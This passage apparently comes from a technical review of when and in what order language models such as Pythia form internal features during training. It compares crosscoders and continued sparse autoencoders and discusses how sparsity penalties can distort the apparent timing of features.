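Another control would be to train both SAEs on random vectors drawn from a normal distribution with the same covariances as the real activations. This would keep the variances but remove the features, so any ranking that survived would come from the variances alone. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial dataset could help check for false links, because 5,504 of its features belong to no tree. A method that regularly found parents for those features would be imposing a hierarchy, and the trees it found in a language model would also be suspect.

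## In what order do individual features appear in training?

Researchers can use probes to find when a network learns a distinction, but only if they thought to test for it. With sparse dictionaries, they can also find when features they weren't looking for appear, provided they can recognise the same feature at different checkpoints. Most studies that use sparse dictionaries report that features for single words appear earlier in training than features for abstract concepts. This seems to contradict Jian and Manning's finding that GPT-2 separated classes of verbs before it separated the verbs within each class.

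### Following a feature across checkpoints

Training a separate SAE on each checkpoint makes features hard to follow, because even SAEs trained on identical activations learn partly different latents. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one dictionary for many checkpoints. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on a middle layer of two Pythia models at 32 checkpoints. For each token, the crosscoder takes in the activations from all 32 checkpoints and computes a single coefficient zᵢ for each latent i. It then rebuilds the activation at checkpoint t as

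ŷᵗ = z₁d₁ᵗ + … + zₘdₘᵗ + bᵗ,

where each checkpoint has its own directions dᵢᵗ and its own constant vector bᵗ. The directions can have any length, and the training loss penalises the size of each contribution zᵢdᵢᵗ. A direction that doesn't help at some checkpoint therefore shrinks towards zero there, so its length shows roughly how strongly the network represented the feature at that moment. Ge and colleagues checked this with probes that predicted, from each checkpoint's activations, whether a latent would fire. The probes made fewer errors at checkpoints where the latent's direction was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87.

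Xu, Huang and colleagues had earlier used a simpler method in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024). They trained an SAE on the first checkpoint of Pythia-410M, then continued training it on each later checkpoint in order. Each latent keeps its place in the dictionary, so a researcher can look up what it responds to at every stage. Because early features might occupy places that later ones would otherwise have taken, Xu and colleagues also ran the procedure backwards from the final checkpoint, and they found the same overall pattern of feature formation.

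The two methods define "the same feature" differently. A crosscoder latent has the same coefficient at every checkpoint, apart from a cutoff for weak contributions. Its direction can change, but if the network gradually extends a feature to more words, the crosscoder needs more latents. A latent in a continued SAE can change what it responds to. Xu and colleagues saw some latents switch from one word to another, so it is doubtful that those latents still represented the same feature.

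### Single words before concepts

Ge and colleagues found two main kinds of latent. Some existed before training began, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. The same pattern appeared in two more Pythia runs with different random starting weights and in a small GPT-2 model. In the first two layers of Pythia-160M, most latents existed from the start.

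Before training, latents respond mainly to single tokens, as in the random networks that Heap and colleagues studied. Xu and colleagues likewise found features for single words, such as "century", at the first checkpoint, while features for concepts, such as user authentication, formed gradually. For each latent, they took the 25 inputs that activated it most strongly at the end of training and measured how similar the activations for those inputs were at each checkpoint, compared with random inputs. For single words, the similarity was high from the start, but this is almost guaranteed because 25 occurrences of "century" all begin as the same vector in any network.

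In Pythia-6.9B, Ge and colleagues used simple rules to identify three known types of feature that form during training. Previous-token features, which fire on whatever follows a particular word, appeared at about steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000, as did features that fire throughout a particular kind of text. An induction feature helps a model continue a repeated sequence. If the text contains "A B" and later another "A", the feature fires on the second "A" and makes "B" more probable. This requires information about which token followed the first "A", which previous-token features supply. Previous-token features therefore appear first because induction features depend on them, regardless of how broad or narrow either type is.

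Ge and colleagues also had a language model rate the complexity of 100 emergent latents from 1, for a single word, to 5, for a theme that unites diverse contexts. More complex latents tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in when they peak. Since the scale partly measures how general a feature is, this is weak evidence that more general features come later. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, also used SAEs to find when features for semantic categories emerge, and reported clear thresholds in both training time and model size.

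### Which features the model relies on

A feature may exist long before it affects the output. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore measured when each feature mattered for subject-verb agreement. They trained a crosscoder on three checkpoints of Pythia-1B, taken after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens (about steps 500, 2,000 and 143,000). For each latent and checkpoint, they estimated how much removing the latent would shift the log-probabilities from the correct verb form towards the wrong one. The table shows each checkpoint's share of each latent's total effect.

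| What the latent detects | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans" | 53% | 33% | 15% |
| The noun "woman" | 55% | 10% | 34% |
| Plural nouns for people | 2% | 68% | 30% |
| Names and titles of several words | 8% | 15% | 77% |
| Prepositions | 0% | 1% | 99% |

Detectors of particular words and word pieces mattered most at the first checkpoint, and detectors of grammatical groups mattered later. The model's accuracy on the task had passed 90% by 4 billion tokens and hardly changed after that, even though the features it depended on kept changing.

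A low percentage doesn't show that the feature was missing, because the model may have represented prepositions at 4 billion tokens without yet using them for this task. Prepositions matter for agreement because a phrase such as "near the desk" can separate a subject from its verb. In Pythia-160M, Ge and colleagues found a similar sequence for sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", with latents for plural nouns appearing before latents that mark the end of the intervening phrase. People labeled the latents in the table by inspecting examples, and labeled only those with large estimated effects, so the table is not a sample of everything the model represents.

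### From word frequencies to longer patterns

The model's predictions change in a more regular order. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that early in training, four language models predicted words roughly by overall frequency, whatever the context. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* tested what comes next by giving Pythia artificial text. In one version, the researchers drew each token at random according to its overall frequency. In another, they drew each token according to how often it follows the preceding one in Pythia's training data.

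One artificial text reproduces only the frequencies of single tokens, and a second reproduces the frequencies of token pairs. A model that knows only the pair frequencies predicts the second text as well as possible, whereas a model that looks further back will rely on patterns that the text doesn't contain. Pythia's loss reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, first on the single-token text and then on the pair text. It then rose on both until about step 1,000, as the models began to use longer contexts. Later it fell again, apparently because the models had learned to infer each text's statistics from the preceding tokens. Smaller models partly lost this ability towards the end of training.

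*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) extended the comparison to patterns of five words. Across 1,418 checkpoints of transformers and two other architectures, the models' predictions correlated most strongly with single-word frequencies early in training, then with the frequencies of word pairs, and then with those of progressively longer patterns. After only 10 to 100 steps, the predictions also correlated with how similar a word's meaning was to the meanings of the words before it. When similarity was measured with one set of word vectors, this correlation peaked at the same time as the correlation with single-word frequency. But similarity in that set was closely related to frequency, so the early peak is not good evidence that the models had learned meanings.

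These stages run from coarse to fine in an exact sense, because each one subdivides the groups of contexts that the model treated alike at the previous stage. A model that has learned only word frequencies treats all contexts alike. Word pairs divide the contexts by their last word, and three-word patterns divide each of those groups by the word before. For example, the contexts that end in "to the" are a subset of those that end in "the". In the invented language that Wang and colleagues studied, the model learned "global" statistics before "local" ones. This is compatible with the coarse-to-fine order, because "local" there refers to rules that hold for few words, not to words that stand close together.

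Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, found a similar sequence without using a dictionary or choosing the stages in advance. They tracked how flat the loss is around the current weights, using the local learning coefficient λ. The volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the local minimum falls roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε shrinks. If a network has one weight w and its loss is w², the range of weights within this limit has width 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. A lower λ therefore means that the loss is flatter and more changes to the weights leave it almost unchanged.

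In a two-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters, the estimated λ rose and fell during training, with brief plateaus. Hoogland and colleagues used the plateaus to divide training into five stages, then looked for what changed in each. The model learned word pairs until step 900, then common longer patterns until step 6,500. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) adds that some of the longer patterns have gaps. Attention heads that attend to the previous token formed next, followed by heads that perform induction, and the model converged in the last stage. (Attention heads bring information from other positions in the text to the current one.) Previous-token features also came before induction features in the crosscoder, so this part of the order doesn't depend on using a dictionary.

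When features appear depends on how the model is trained. He and colleagues trained small language models that differed only in the learning rate of the unembedding matrix, then fitted crosscoders to the rows of that matrix. The median latent peaked at step 64 with the standard rate, at step 32 with four times that rate and at step 128 with a quarter of it. The final losses differed by no more than 0.06 nats. Differences in timing between parts of a network, or between models, can therefore reflect training speed as well as difficulty.

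### What happens to a feature afterwards

Most latents that form during training persist. Ge and colleagues found that the majority were present at more than 60% of their 32 checkpoints, or at least 20. Only 12 of the checkpoints come from after step 10,000, so a latent present at 20 or more must have appeared by about step 2,000. Most emergent features in this dictionary therefore arose in the first 1.5% of training, and the late induction features are exceptions.

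The number of features that disappear depends on which checkpoints researchers include. In Pythia-1B's unembedding matrix, He and colleagues classified 24% of latents as peaking early and then decaying. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, the share fell to 0.02%. Much of the apparent loss therefore comes from the weights moving away from their random starting values.

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, reported that broad features survive much more often than narrow ones. They trained separate SAEs at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and matched latents that fired on similar tokens. Among latents present at step 1,000, 43% of the quarter with the most widely spread activations survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of the quarter with the least spread. This would suggest that the broadest features settle first,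 but the comparison excludes most narrow latents, because a latent counted as alive only if it fired on at least 0.5% of tokens and the average latent in these SAEs fires on about 0.07%. Latents near the cutoff can also be counted as dead because they fire slightly less often. "Broad" here refers to the spread of a latent's activations rather than the generality of its meaning, and some of the most important long-lived latents respond to the boundaries between bytes.

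Features often change direction without changing what they respond to. In Ge's crosscoder, most directions from before step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular to those from after it, and the directions kept rotating slowly until training ended. Xu and colleagues also saw directions drift after a feature's meaning had settled. When Stecher and colleagues replaced the final directions of 51 long-lived latents with their directions from step 1,000, the model's loss rose by 0.96 nats, about as much as when they removed the latents altogether (0.90). So a probe trained at one checkpoint can fail at a later one even if the network still makes the distinction the probe was trained to detect.

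Single features were rarely split across latents active at different times in training, and the crosscoder's dictionary probably caused the splits that did occur. Ge and colleagues found three latents for long stretches of repeated text, each active during a different period of training. Larger dictionaries had more such latents, but at nearly every checkpoint after step 2,000 only one was active. The network seems to have had a single feature whose firing pattern changed slightly, and larger dictionaries split it into more latents.

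Other features became narrower or merged. One of Xu's latents at first fired on "firm" in every sense, including "a firm mattress", but by the end of training it fired mainly on "firm" meaning a company. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, Bayazit and colleagues found an early detector of main verbs that worked only in English, while many later features covered several languages. This is a fine-to-coarse order, but the evidence is mixed. A feature for words meaning "boss" covered five languages and already had an effect after 6 billion tokens. The overlap between the features most important for agreement in English, French, Spanish and Portuguese fell slightly by 55 billion tokens, then rose well above its starting level by 341 billion.

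### Words first or classes first?

The early features for single words are compatible with the early separation of verb classes, because the features concern the model's input and the separation concerns its predictions. A latent for "gave" shows that the activations identify a word the model has read, while Jian and Manning compared the nouns that the model predicted later in the sentence. Even in an untrained network, the activations for "gave", "sold" and "walked" differ, but the network has not yet learned to predict different nouns after them. As it learns, its predictions can depend on the verb's class before they depend on the specific verb.

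Whether a feature for a single word is fine or coarse also depends on what we compare it with. A latent for "firm" is narrower than one for nouns, but coarser than one for "firm" as a company, because it covers every context that ends in "firm". A feature for companies in general includes other words but excludes "firm" when it describes a mattress, so neither it nor the latent for "firm" contains the other. The order from words to concepts is therefore not simply an order from narrow to broad.

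Bayazit and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with classes coming first, because their early word detectors did affect the model's predictions. But a model can treat a class uniformly without having one feature for it. For example, one model could have a single latent for plural nouns that makes "are" more probable, and another could have a separate latent with the same effect for each of a hundred plural nouns. Both models would make the same predictions after every noun, and Jian and Manning's measure would find no difference between the nouns in either model. A dictionary, however, would show a general feature in the first model and word-specific features in the second.

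Some evidence suggests that the general feature does exist early. A probe trained by He and colleagues could recognise plural subjects in Pythia-6.9B by step 512. It worked on nouns that were not in the probe's training data, so it must have relied on something that plural nouns share. At about the same step in Pythia-1B, however, the features in Bayazit's crosscoder were mostly word-specific detectors. The studies may differ because they used different layers and model sizes, but the crosscoder could also have missed the shared feature.

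Absorption could have caused this, since the sparsity penalty favours a single latent that combines the direction for a particular noun with the direction for plurals. Such a latent fires on only one noun, so it looks word-specific even if its effect on the verb comes from the plural direction.

A penalty can also make a feature seem to arise later and more suddenly than it did. Take a latent with a coefficient of 1 whose feature has true strength s at some checkpoint. If the penalty is 0.4 per unit of length, the crosscoder chooses the length n that minimises

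(s − n)² + 0.4n,

which gives n = s − 0.2, or zero if s is less than 0.2. A feature that grows steadily from zero is therefore invisible until it reaches a strength of 0.2. Bayazit and colleagues used a penalty of this form. Ge and colleagues used one that levels off for large contributions, but their cutoff also removes weak ones. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compares the standard penalty with BatchTopK, which has none. Abstract features that start weak would lose most from a penalty, while features for single words are strong from the start.

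Measuring both orders on the same checkpoints would help separate the network's behaviour from the dictionary's. A researcher could record when the model's predictions for giving and motion verbs diverge, and train a probe for the class on some verbs and test it on others. Crosscoders with different penalties could then show whether a latent for the class appears at the same time. If the probe succeeds before any such latent appears, the researcher could remove the probe's direction from the activations to test whether the model was already using it. If removing it changes the predictions for all the verbs in a class, the model had a shared feature that the dictionary missed.
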